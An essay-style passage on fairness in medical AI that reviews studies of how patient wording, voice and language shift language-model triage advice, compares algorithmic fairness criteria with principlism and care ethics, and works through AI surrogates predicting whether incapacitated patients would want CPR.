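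In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took 61 summaries of cancer patients with questions attached and 147 health questions from Reddit, and altered each in nine ways. Two changed or removed the patient's gender. The others made the language more uncertain or more colourful, added exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, or put everything in lower or upper case. Four models, including GPT-4, then advised whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or receive a test or other resource.

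Models' answers vary even when the question stays the same, so the researchers compared these changes with those from asking the same question again. Colourful language altered the advice about managing at home 12.9 percentage points more often than asking again did. Extra spaces altered it 6.4 points more often, although they contain no information about the patient. With colourful language, models also wrongly told people to stay at home 5.9 points more often. After the researchers added spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

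A language model wrote the colourful versions, and it may have made some patients sound more or less ill, in which case doctors might have changed their advice too. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) examines whether clinicians and models react in the same way. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison, using 6,232 versions of 1,954 cases. Ten physicians assessed a subset of the versions, and none saw two versions of the same case.

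On the original wording, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more than individual physicians did (90.5%). With colourful language, its accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points, much more than the physicians' did, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 15.9. MedGemma, a medical model, started with the lowest accuracy but never lost more than 3.6 points. A hospital that chose a model by its accuracy on tidy cases could therefore choose one that performs badly on real messages.

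The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority advice had stayed the same after rewording. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points on average across the four kinds of rewording, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 13.0. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but this comparison favours them because the researchers had removed the cases in which their majority advice changed.

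The two experiments found errors in different directions. In *The Medium is the Message*, rewording tended to reduce the care that models recommended. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, models recommended more unnecessary care than physicians did, and rewording often made this worse. The experiments used different models and measures, and the earlier paper had noted that a given change would not reliably shift advice in one direction. A hospital therefore could not correct the errors by adding a fixed amount of caution.

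#### Whole accounts in the patient's voice

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, came closer to the concerns of narrative medicine than studies of typing errors and extra spaces, because they changed the whole account. They had a language model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in three voices, one clinical, one that expressed worries about money and work, and one that used family, tradition and metaphor. Twelve openly available models then chose a diagnosis or treatment from a list. They were wrong 36.5% of the time with the clinical voice and 46.2% of the time with the other two.

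One case concerns a shopkeeper with Pick's disease, a form of dementia. In the clinical version, he denies having hallucinations, and eight of eleven models gave the right diagnosis. In the version with metaphors, he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and eight of the eleven chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations.

The voices differed in more than style. The patients' versions were over twice as long as the clinical ones and usually added some medically relevant detail, and the researchers generated them with a setting that made the wording more random. Three physicians found no missing or altered facts in a sample, but they did not try to diagnose the cases, so we do not know whether doctors would also have done worse. The physicians rated the metaphorical voice, in which a shopkeeper says that words "hide from my tongue like shy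 birds in a thicket", as the least realistic. However, in 84 cases the version about money and work happened to include the entire original text, so missing facts cannot explain why the models were still 6.8 points less accurate than with the clinical voice.

Telling the models to ignore the patient's manner of speaking narrowed the gap by only 14%, mainly by lowering accuracy for the clinical voice by 1.3 points. Accuracy for the other voices hardly changed. Models did better when they rewrote the patient's account as a clinical summary and then answered from the summary. In the eleven models that could do this, the gap fell from 9.8 to 4.7 points, and accuracy for the patients' voices rose by 3.9 points.

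But the summaries were edited accounts of the kind Chambers describes. About a third of those based on the patients' versions gave an age in years that the patient had not stated, and it was typically about eight years off. Many also included an invented measurement or dose. The model was instructed to leave out emotions, money worries and family pressures. Those details may not matter for an exam question about dementia, but in the carer's case the same instructions would probably produce a summary that omits the child.

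Singh and colleagues could measure only the harm a patient's voice does, because the exam cases already contained the information the models needed. Charon hypothesizes that listening reveals things the chart lacks. To test this, researchers would need cases in which the right answer depends on something found only in the patient's account.

Clinicians' notes are not a neutral substitute. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) reports that stigmatizing language in them also skews models' decisions. The paper distinguishes between language that blames patients, language that casts doubt on them (such as a note that a patient "claims" to be in pain) and language that maligns their character. The researchers' instructions for cleaning up notes also target clinically irrelevant social details that could trigger bias. Anyone applying these instructions to the carer's chart has to decide whether the mention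 of her child is such a detail.

#### Other people's opinions and the patient's language

Narrative ethics invites relatives and friends to add their accounts, but those accounts can mislead a model. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined 960 responses from OpenAI's health tool, launched in January 2026, to versions of 60 cases written by clinicians. When family or friends played down the symptoms in borderline cases, the odds of a change in advice were almost twelve times as high, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. The patient's race and sex had no significant effect, although the study could not rule out differences large enough to matter.

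A patient's expectations seem to have less influence. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatments. When they asked the same positive question twice, the two answers agreed about the evidence 76.2% of the time. Agreement fell to 72.0% when they asked one positive and one negative question, such as whether a treatment works and whether it does not work. Most of the inconsistency therefore occurred even without a change in wording. The effect of wording was no larger in plain language than in technical language, but it grew over longer conversations in which the patient kept pressing the same view.

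The language a patient writes in can change a model's advice even when the symptoms are the same. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described a persistent headache, blurred vision and nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times each. The model rated the symptoms as almost equally severe in all six, but it recommended the emergency room in 30% of the English and Arabic runs and in none of the Japanese or Hindi ones. Adding that the patient was in the United States raised the rate by up to 76.7 percentage points for languages other than English, while saying that an English speaker was in Tokyo lowered it from 30% to 6.7%. Wong concludes that the model was inferring the patient's country from her language. That inference may help someone in Tokyo, where the usual route to care may be different, but it could harm a Japanese speaker in Chicago. The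 experiment covered one set of symptoms and one model, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

#### Hearing the patient

Some models can also process speech. Tam and Chen (2025), in *MedVoiceBias*, converted 170 cases into speech using 36 synthetic voices and asked six models whether the patient needed surgery. One model recommended surgery in 54% of cases when given text and 89% when given audio. Another model's rate fell from 27% to 5%. Some models also changed their answers when given transcripts of the recordings that had small transcription errors, so the patient's voice cannot be the whole explanation.

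The comparison between voices is more informative. One model recommended surgery for 85% of the cases when they were presented in young voices and 74% of the same cases in old ones. Some of that gap may be because the older voices were harder to transcribe accurately. When the researchers asked the models to identify the disease before deciding, differences between male and female voices disappeared, but five of the six models still treated young and old voices differently.

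Tam and Chen also varied the speaker's expression (happy, sad or confused, for example). They could learn little about its effect, because five of the six models identified the expression correctly at most 17% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among the six options. Most of these models would probably have missed the grief that Ms Lambert's doctor heard in her voice and detected only that her son's legs were weak.

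## Which of these limits the fairness criteria share

Ahmad's claim implies that the two fairness criteria have the same shortcomings as Western bioethics, because both stress consistent treatment. The criteria could share the limits of the four principles because computer scientists took their idea of fairness from bioethics, or because the two fields independently rely on the same assumption.

### Where the criteria came from

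The founding papers offer little evidence that the criteria came from bioethics. Hardt and colleagues cite fifteen works in the paper that introduced the equal opportunity criterion, and none is about medical ethics. Most are in computer science. The others include a law review article on how data mining can lead to discrimination, a Federal Reserve report on credit scoring and two White House reports, one of which calls for "equal opportunity by design".

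Dwork and colleagues began with online advertising. A newspaper had reported that a credit card company used a tracking network, which sorted people into 66 groups, to decide which cards to show first-time visitors to its website. The researchers wanted to stop companies from steering minorities towards worse offers. They refer readers to John Rawls and the economists John Roemer and Peyton Young for theories of fairness, and cite Rawls in support of making the similarity metric public.

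The mathematics of individual fairness generalizes an idea from privacy research called differential privacy, which requires that the answer to a question about a database hardly change when someone adds or removes one person's record. Individual fairness replaces the two nearly identical databases with two similar people. Medicine appears in the paper only as a possible application, for example to insurers who estimate disease risk from people's food purchases.

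Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, find that researchers across the field take their ideals of fairness from court cases such as *Griggs v. Duke Power*, from people's intuitions and, less often, from philosophers such as Rawls. *Griggs* concerned job requirements that excluded Black workers. The US Supreme Court decided it in 1971, so the legal ideas behind the criteria are older than Beauchamp and Childress's book.

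Citations do not record every influence. Beauchamp and Childress also drew on Rawls, but two fields can use the same philosopher without one having learned from the other.

There is better evidence for a shared assumption. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) matches individual fairness with "justice as consistency", an idea from Aristotle, to whom philosophers also usually trace formal justice. The equal opportunity criterion uses a version of this idea, counting all patients with the need as equals, whatever their group. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) similarly compares fairness criteria with philosophical doctrines of equal opportunity to find what research on algorithms has overlooked. Such comparisons can be informative even if the computer scientists never read the philosophers.

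The criteria and principlism therefore share the assumption that fairness involves treating like cases alike, and the evidence supports the word "inherit" only in this weaker sense. A shared assumption brings only the faults that follow from it, whereas criteria derived from bioethics might be expected to have most of its faults. Each objection therefore has to be tested separately.

### Abstraction

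Hardt and colleagues call their criterion "oblivious". To check it, a hospital needs only three facts about each patient: her group, whether she has the need and whether the model selected her. If the extra-care score misses the woman who is the sole carer of a disabled child, she counts as one false negative, just as she would if she lived alone.

The researchers chose this approach partly because interpreting individual features would require subjective judgment or assumptions about causes. The approach also protects privacy, since a hospital can adjust its thresholds using only aggregate figures. But it treats patients almost entirely as what Benhabib calls "generalized others."

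This is a limit of the criterion and not necessarily of the model. A model might use a note about the child to give the carer a higher score, but the criterion would reflect that improvement only if it changed the detection rate in one group relative to another.

Individual fairness can account for more, because although it reduces a patient to a point in a metric space, the metric can include the child. Dwork and colleagues suggest that people might help define the metric a service applies to them, perhaps by choosing from a menu, so the carer could choose one that counts dependants.

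However, she could choose only among features that somebody had thought to record. The same feature can also mean different things for different people. One mother may neglect her own health because her son takes up all her time, while another may take her medicine carefully because her son depends on her. A metric that records only "sole carer" would treat them alike.

The objection about abstraction therefore applies fully to equal opportunity and partly to individual fairness. It applies less to principlism, its original target, because a doctor who follows Beauchamp and Childress has to ask a patient what would benefit her.

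### Comparison

A score that misses 40% of the patients in need in every group satisfies equal opportunity just as well as a score that misses nobody. If 200 people are in need in group A and 400 in group B, the first score misses 80 in A and 160 in B.

Fazelpour and Lipton trace this problem to the comparative nature of nearly all fairness criteria, which judge what one person or group receives against what others receive. The philosopher Joel Feinberg pointed out that some injustices are not comparative. Fazelpour and Lipton give the example of a judge who denies parole to every defendant, whatever the facts of the case. All the defendants get the same treatment, but one who deserved parole has suffered an injustice, and he can explain it without mentioning anyone else.

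A patient whose heart failure the score missed is in a slightly different position, because the judge could have considered each case properly, whereas any score will miss some people. A miss that nobody could have prevented is bad luck. But she has suffered a non-comparative injustice if the hospital owed her something better, for example if it left a cheap blood test out of the model to save money and the test would have identified her. Deciding whether it owed her something better requires a view of what hospitals owe their patients, which neither criterion provides. Individual fairness would allow the hospital to give every patient in need a 60% chance of a place, or to give them all a 10% chance.

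Developers can reply that accuracy is a separate requirement, and Hardt and colleagues use a loss function to choose among the models that satisfy their criterion. This separation is reasonable as long as everyone remembers that the criterion covers only part of fairness. According to Fazelpour and Lipton, many researchers forget this, presenting their measures as definitions of fairness and describing any algorithm that satisfies them as fair.

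Principlism does not have this limit, although formal justice on its own would have it. Beneficence and the decent minimum of health care give a patient claims that do not depend on what other patients receive.

Group criteria compare only the groups that someone has chosen. Fazelpour and Lipton mention employees whose height or weight affects their appraisals but not their work. Likewise, a hospital that compares detection rates by race and sex would not discover that its score misses more illness in heavier patients. Individual fairness does better here if its metric measures only how ill patients are. A heavy patient and a thin one who are equally ill are then at a distance of zero, so the model must give them the same chance of detection.

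### Relationships

Suppose the extra-care score selects the carer, but a nurse phones while the carer is at an appointment with her son, leaves a message and never phones again. The carer still counts as a true positive. Individual fairness likewise concerns only her chance of getting a place, not what happens afterwards.

McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *When Your Only Tool Is A Hammer*, warn that people may mistake fairness in a model's predictions for fairness in patients' health. The difference might become clear only in the long term, too late to help the clinicians who had to decide about those patients. Two of the paper's four authors work in the bioethics department of a children's hospital in Toronto. Their objection shows that people trained in bioethics do not necessarily think of fairness as consistent treatment.

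Maccaro (2026), in *Algorithmic ethics and healthcare pluralism*, gives an example from field studies in Benin, where nurses assessing children for malaria had imported triage apps but often disregarded their recommendations. The nurses relied mainly on what parents told them, how the child seemed, earlier illnesses and whether the family had recently travelled. An analyst could calculate an app's detection rate for every region of the country without learning anything about these conversations with parents, although the children's care depended on them. The nurses may also have missed cases, and an analyst could not tell how many from the conversations alone.

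Ahmad's comparison works best for this limit. Beauchamp and Childress treat caring as a virtue, apart from justice, and the criteria separate fairness from care in the same way. But principlism does cover caring, in another chapter, while a developer who has satisfied a fairness criterion has no comparable account of care to consult.

### Authority

Someone has to choose the groups, the label and the similarity metric, and neither criterion specifies who, although Dwork and colleagues hope that a regulator or a civil rights organization will supply the metric. In a summary of a talk on the same work, they observe that many institutions already use similarity metrics but often keep them hidden, and that stating the metric opens it to public debate. Individual fairness therefore at least makes the choice of metric explicit. Under equal opportunity, the choice of label is easier to overlook,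 because the label enters the calculation as a column of data that looks like a record of the truth.

Birhane (2021), in *Algorithmic injustice*, argues that whoever collects data decides what is worth measuring, which makes some things visible and others invisible, and that cleaning the data then removes context that might have revealed these decisions. As an alternative, Birhane proposes relational ethics, which starts from the idea that people become who they are through their relations with others. It draws on ubuntu, a philosophy from sub-Saharan Africa, and on the Black feminist Patricia Hill Collins, who distinguishes knowledge gained by reasoning from a distance from wisdom gained through lived experience. On this view, people harmed by an algorithm understand the harm in a way that its developers cannot learn from data alone.

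Birhane and Cummins (2019), in *Algorithmic Injustices*, had already set out four commitments of relational ethics. For the extra-care programme, they would mean that the hospital should

- start with the patients whom the score serves worst, and not with a solution that suits the majority;
- find out why some people rarely see a doctor before trying to predict who will need care;
- recognize that classifying people as "high need" changes how others treat them and does not merely describe them;
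- keep its definition of fairness open to revision, because ideas of fairness change over time.

This is good advice about where to begin, but the hospital would still have to make its own decisions. Suppose patients in outlying villages want a mobile clinic, dialysis patients in the city want transport, and the hospital can afford only one. Both groups speak from experience, so their experience alone would not settle the choice. Birhane acknowledges this limit, describing the article as critical reflection that does not offer solutions.

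McCradden and colleagues worry that after someone has made these choices, developers and clinicians may come to believe that a fairness adjustment has made a model objective. Some health differences between groups are biological, and a model should take them into account. Others come from prejudice or lack of access to care, and some have both kinds of cause, which are hard to separate. Whoever adjusts the model has to decide which differences to correct, and clinicians who later use it may not realize that anyone decided. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, therefore recommends asking who set the standards as well as whether the results are equal.

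Principlism also has this limit, since Beauchamp and Childress do not settle who should specify justice in a particular hospital. Impartiality is not the cause, because a hospital that openly favoured carers would still need someone to decide who counts as a carer. Care ethics and narrative medicine have the same limit, because someone has to decide whose needs to attend to first and whose accounts to hear.

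### Making an exception and finding a pattern

Suppose the score does not select the carer, but a nurse who knows about the carer's son asks the hospital to give her a place anyway. Under principlism, the staff can specify the rule further, so that it gives places to sole carers who would otherwise have to miss their own treatment. Alternatively, they can override the rule in her case if they meet the conditions on balancing.

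The equal opportunity criterion gives them no guidance. In the earlier example with two groups, the score identified 80% of the 200 patients in need in A and 80% of the 400 in B. Adding the carer, who belongs to A, brings the rate there to 161 out of 200, or 80.5%. The hospital would have to find two more patients in B to restore exact equality. In practice it would tolerate such a small difference, but then the criterion provides no reason for or against the exception.

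Under individual fairness, an exception for one patient affects others. If the carer is guaranteed a place, the woman with the identical chart must be guaranteed one too, unless the hospital changes the metric to include the child. This may be useful because, like specification, it forces staff to ask who else is in a similar position.

People can revise a fairness criterion, and Dwork and colleagues expect the metric to need continual refinement. But the criteria include no account of when to revise them or set them aside. Fazelpour and Lipton recommend treating an ideal of fairness as a hypothesis about how to solve a particular injustice, and revising it if it fails to address the complaints of those affected. This resembles reflective equilibrium, but it is advice about using the criteria and not part of them.

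The flexibility of principlism also leaves room for favouritism. Staff who can override a rule for the carer can also override it for a colleague's mother. Tomlinson found that Beauchamp and Childress often justify such verdicts in a single sentence. Staff would find it harder to argue for an exception to a fixed number.

A criterion can also reveal patterns that nobody would notice at the bedside. Suppose a score finds 80% of the patients in need in group A but only 60% in group B. A nurse who knows five such patients in each group would expect the score to have found four in A and three in B. About 36% of the time, though, it would by chance have found at least as many of her patients in B as in A. She could listen carefully to all ten and still have no reason to suspect a problem, whereas the gap would be clear in data from thousands of patients.

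The racial disparity in the cost-based score was of this kind. A doctor might well have noticed that one Black patient was too ill to be left out of the programme, but she could not have noticed that Black patients were sicker, on average, than white patients with the same score. The patients affected could not have known this from their own experience either, which is a problem for any view that always ranks lived experience above statistics.

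*Predictably unequal* argues that replacing the score with human judgment would only hide such unfairness, because formal predictions are open to public and mathematical scrutiny in a way that doctors' unrecorded judgments are not. Several critics of fairness criteria accept at least part of this argument. McCradden and colleagues call these methods valuable for highlighting inequalities in health, and Birhane and Cummins consider technical solutions necessary, though often superficial.

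Finding a gap does not explain it. The score might find fewer cases in B because doctors order fewer tests for patients there, or because the illness causes different symptoms in them. The detection rates could be the same either way, but the hospital would need to change its doctors' habits in the first situation and the model in the second. The gap also does not establish who should act. Fazelpour and Lipton point out that a disparity may have developed over decades through many people's decisions, while the current decision-maker controls only its own predictions. They take the mathematical conflicts between fairness criteria to show that one institution cannot remove every disparity at once by changing its predictions, not that fairness is impossible.

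### Auditing a policy and deciding about a patient

Defenders of the criteria can answer many of these objections by distinguishing two uses. A hospital uses a criterion as an audit if it calculates detection rates every few months and investigates any gaps. It uses the criterion as a decision rule if it sets thresholds to satisfy the criterion and then enrols whomever the score selects. Care ethicists and advocates of narrative medicine are concerned with how clinicians should attend to patients, which an audit does not determine, so their objections would apply only to decision rules. This distinction resembles the one between justifying a rule impartially and deliberating at the bedside.

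Using the criteria to detect unfairness fits what their inventors intended, at least partly. Hardt and colleagues describe their aim as "measuring unfairness, rather than proving fairness", although they also explain how to enforce their criterion. Dwork and colleagues say their framework can detect unfairness as well as prevent it.

The reply answers the objection about abstraction. Hospitals count infections without recording each patient's fears, and nobody concludes that nurses should ignore those fears. Likewise, counting missed cases doesn't imply that staff should ignore what the count leaves out. An audit also leaves staff free to make exceptions, so the nurse can get the carer a place without breaking any rule.

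An audit can even be less abstract than the model it examines because, as Dwork and colleagues note, an auditor can define fairness using data that the model never receives. A hospital could survey a sample of patients about who depends on them, include the answers in a fairness metric, and check whether the model's score treats carers appropriately.

The reply fails against the objection about comparison. An audit is meant to find injustices, so it is defective if there is a kind it cannot find. If the score misses 40% of cases in every group, an audit for equal opportunity will find no problem, so the hospital needs a second check, such as a minimum detection rate. The objection about authority also remains, since whoever chooses the groups and the label determines what the audit can find.

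Audits also tend to turn into decision rules. A hospital that has to publish the gap in its detection rates has a reason to adjust its thresholds until the gap disappears. Companies can use a good audit result to deflect criticism, which Fazelpour and Lipton call claiming a "certificate of fairness". Their example is Pymetrics, a hiring platform that described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based on one measure, demographic parity.

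Enforcing a measure can do harm that calculating it would not. Fazelpour and Lipton describe a study of admissions to a graduate programme in computer science, in which a model had to admit men and women at equal rates without using their gender. The model favoured applicants in subfields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction. Women who applied to work on machine learning, which had fewer women, were worse off. That study concerned demographic parity, but equal opportunity might have similar effects. A model that had to find more cases among women without using patients' sex might give extra weight to thyroid disease, which is more common in women, and do nothing for a woman with heart failure.

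Some evidence also comes from medicine. In a Stanford study reported by Massive Science (2021), researchers varied how strict the fairness requirement on each model was, across 25 combinations of dataset, clinical outcome and patient characteristic. They concluded that such constraints were not enough to promote health equity and "may actively work against" it.

Even a genuine audit can affect bedside care. Maccaro uses "digital paternalism" for situations where clinicians have to justify departing from an algorithm but not following it, partly because they fear liability. If the hospital has announced that its score passed a fairness audit, the nurse who wants a place for the carer may find it harder to persuade her colleagues that the score is wrong. Her attention to the patient then carries less weight, even though the audit offers no guidance on how to attend to the patient.

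A hospital could reduce this problem by auditing its staff's final decisions as well as the score's recommendations. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* defends algorithms that deliberately work better for disadvantaged patients, even though this would violate equal opportunity, as long as the decisions clinicians make with them are fair.

An audit of final decisions would include the exceptions that nurses obtain for patients they know. Suppose they obtain 40 in a year, 35 of them for patients in A, although B has twice as many people in need. Each exception may be a good decision, and no single nurse would have reason to notice the imbalance. Once the audit found it, the hospital could look for patients in B whose circumstances nobody had asked about.

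## A test case: predicting whether an incapacitated patient would want resuscitation

A hospital cannot ask a patient in a coma about her circumstances. If her heart stops, staff will normally attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which involves chest compressions and often electric shocks and a ventilator, unless her notes contain a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order, so someone has to decide beforehand whether to write one. This decision is the main example in Ahmad's paper on AI surrogates.

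### Deciding for someone who cannot decide

Doctors first look for an advance directive, in which the patient set out her wishes while she could still make decisions. If there is none, a relative or someone else she trusted usually acts as her surrogate. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* describes the two standards that surrogates should apply. Under substituted judgement, they make the decision the patient would have made. If they know too little about her preferences, they apply the best-interest standard and choose the option with the best outcome for her. Countries differ in how they use the standards, and British legislation combines them.

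*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two parts of substituted judgement, the factual question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances and the moral claim that people should act on the answer. A daughter who knows that her father would refuse CPR and still wants the doctors to try has answered the factual question correctly but rejects the moral claim.

At least 70% of deaths in American intensive care units follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and only about 5% of these patients can make that decision themselves.

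### How often relatives are right

To measure surrogates' accuracy, researchers ask competent people what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combined 16 such studies, with 19,526 paired responses from 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed her preferences with them beforehand.

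Ahmad cites this review for the statement that accuracy "rarely" exceeds 68%, but 68% is the overall accuracy, not an upper limit. In the studies of dementia scenarios collected in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

Surprisingly, *I Wish I Knew* reports that talking to the patient doesn't seem to help surrogates predict her choices, and only makes them less likely to say that they don't know. But in one of the dementia studies, with 60 patient-surrogate pairs, some surrogates listened while the patient discussed her values with a researcher, and they predicted her choices better than surrogates who had not listened. Advocates of narrative medicine would expect this result, though one small study cannot outweigh the review.

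Some of the surrogates' errors may have come from applying the best-interest standard when the researchers wanted substituted judgement, rather than from misunderstanding the patient. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences.

### Predicting preferences from other people's answers

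*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested whether a simple rule could predict patients' treatment preferences as accurately as surrogates do. The rule predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it gave her at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are above 68%, probably because the scenarios the researchers could use were easier than the rest.

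The rule uses only the patient's prognosis. In one of the surveys behind it, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts refusal for every patient in that state, so it is wrong about the other 25%. It would still satisfy equalized odds, because in every group it correctly predicts all the refusals and is wrong about everyone else. It would also satisfy individual fairness, because it makes the same prediction for all these patients.

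Shalowitz and colleagues wanted to identify the minority by adding personal characteristics. They imagine a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in this situation, they consider this strong evidence that he would too.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor" based on this idea. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they suggested large surveys that would record people's age, ethnicity, religion, occupation, attitudes and relevant experiences, along with the treatment each person would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of people similar to an incapacitated patient to estimate what she would want.

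Critics objected that this does not respect the patient's autonomy, because the prediction does not come from her own values. A man who had broken with his community's customs might get a prediction based on them. In reply, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model further, on material by or about the patient. This could include emails, interviews, questionnaires, health records and, if she agreed, social media posts.

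### What the prototypes have achieved

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first predictor built with machine learning. It used survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want CPR. One model used only demographic data, another used data that health records are likely to contain, and a third used more information about the person's preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners did, and the best result was 70.6%.

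That figure is hard to judge without knowing what percentage of people wanted CPR. If 65% did, a model that predicted "yes" for everybody would be right 65% of the time.

Language models have had similar results. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng reports that GPT-4, now an old model, predicted people's choices between treatments with 70.5% accuracy. In another experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% to 64% when it saw ten of a person's earlier choices instead of five, and then levelled off.

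*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, 86.7% agreement between participants and an AI agent for advance care planning. But if people see the agent's answer before they settle on their own, its reasons may persuade them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a correct prediction.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, are encouraged by a study that interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy in predicting treatment preferences would be much better than most surrogates achieve. However, the study's 85% is relative to people's own consistency. If people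 repeated their answers 80% of the time, the simulations would have matched them only 68% of the time, the same accuracy as surrogates.

Hospitals are not yet using any of these systems. Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, found that no clinic had adopted one in the 18 years since the original proposal. They attribute this to developers designing predictors as sophisticated advance directives that give the same few general preferences in every setting. A doctor treating a severe brain injury needs help with a sequence of specific decisions as the prognosis becomes clearer. As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not yet completed and tested a detailed prototype of their proposal. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a project in Singapore that is still at the proof-of-concept stage.

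### Equal rates of DNR advice

Ahmad's first scenario concerns demographic parity. In American hospitals, Black patients are less likely than white patients to have DNR orders. A hospital could require an AI surrogate to advise against CPR equally often in both groups, but Ahmad warns that this could erase real differences in what patients want.

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 patients in group A would refuse CPR, compared with 200 of 1,000 in group B. An AI surrogate that predicted every patient's choice correctly would advise against CPR for 40% of A and 20% of B. To equalize the rates at 30%, it would have to recommend CPR for 100 patients in A who would refuse it and advise against CPR for 100 patients in B who would want it.

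This is a good objection to demographic parity, but it does not apply to equal opportunity, which compares only patients with the same preference. The accurate surrogate satisfies equal opportunity because it detects every refusal in both groups. But it would fail one of the audits Ahmad recommends later in the paper, which checks that the groups' outcomes differ by less than 5%. That audit makes sense only if the hospital responds to a larger gap by investigating it, not by adjusting the advice.

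An investigation might find different causes. Some patients in B may want CPR because they expect doctors to stop treating them too soon. Injustice may have caused that mistrust, but the preference is still theirs, and substituted judgement requires the hospital to follow it. Other patients in B may have no DNR order because nobody discussed it with them in a language they understood, in which case their records misstate what they want.

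### Equal error rates and the error nobody can undo

Ahmad's second scenario concerns the two errors the surrogate can make. If it recommends CPR for a patient who would refuse it, clinicians or relatives can still review her treatment afterwards. If it advises against CPR for a patient who wants it, and the hospital follows the advice, she dies. Suppose two systems each assess 1,000 patients, half of whom want CPR.

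| | Advises against CPR for patients who want it | Recommends CPR for patients who would refuse it | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 25 | 150 | 175 |
| System 2 | 150 | 25 | 175 |

Both systems are 82.5% accurate, and if each has the same error rates in every group, both satisfy equalized odds. But system 2 would leave six times as many people to die against their wishes.

Equal opportunity compares only one of the two errors across groups, and which one depends on what counts as a positive prediction. If "positive" means that the patient would refuse CPR, the criterion does not limit how often the system advises against CPR for patients who want it. Ahmad describes equal opportunity more loosely, as an equal chance in every group that the advice matches the patient's preference. A hospital could meet that version by using system 1 for group A and system 2 for group B.

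#### How sure should the system be?

Ahmad proposes training the model with a heavier penalty for wrongful DNR advice, and describes this as fairness based on non-maleficence. The same idea gives a threshold for advising against CPR. Suppose wrongly withholding CPR is ten times as bad as wrongly attempting it, and let *p* be the probability that the patient would refuse it.

- If the hospital withholds CPR, the expected harm is 10 × (1 − *p*).
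- If it attempts CPR, the expected harm is 1 × *p*.

Withholding CPR does less expected harm than giving it only if 10 × (1 − *p*) < *p*, so *p* must be greater than 10/11, or about 91%. More generally, if wrongly withholding CPR is *k* times as bad as wrongly giving it, the threshold is *k*/(*k* + 1).

| Wrongly withholding CPR is | Advise against CPR only above |
|---|---|
| as bad as wrongly attempting it | 50% |
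| 4 times as bad | 80% |
| 10 times as bad | 91% |
| 100 times as bad | 99% |

Ahmad gives an example of a message that an AI surrogate might show a family, reporting a 90% probability that comfort care fits the patient's wishes. If the decision were about CPR and the ratio were ten to one, the expected harm would be 1.0 for withholding CPR and 0.9 for attempting it. A 90% probability would therefore fall just short of justifying withholding CPR, though a family might well think it settled the matter.

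The threshold protects patients who want CPR, but it would also subject many patients to CPR they don't want. Among 100 patients who each have an 85% chance of refusing, about 85 would not want CPR, yet the hospital would attempt it on all 100 if their hearts stopped. A model as accurate as the Swiss prototype might seldom put the probability of refusal above 91%. It would then recommend CPR for almost everyone, and hospitals already attempt CPR by default when there is no DNR order.

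The ratio of ten is also a value judgement, and patients would differ on it. Shalowitz and colleagues report that most Americans consider a permanent coma as bad as death or worse. A patient who dreads that outcome might think an unwanted resuscitation is half as bad as a wrongful death, which would lower her threshold to 67%. The hospital would then have to predict her ratio as well as her choice.

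The threshold can also conflict with equal opportunity. Suppose the model has less information about patients in group B, so that at a 91% threshold it detects 60% of the refusals in A but only 20% in B. To equalize the rates, the hospital might have to lower the threshold in B to 75%. A patient in B at the new threshold would have a one-in-four chance of wanting the CPR that the system advises against. Non-maleficence counts against lowering the threshold, and the hospital would do better to learn more about its patients in B.

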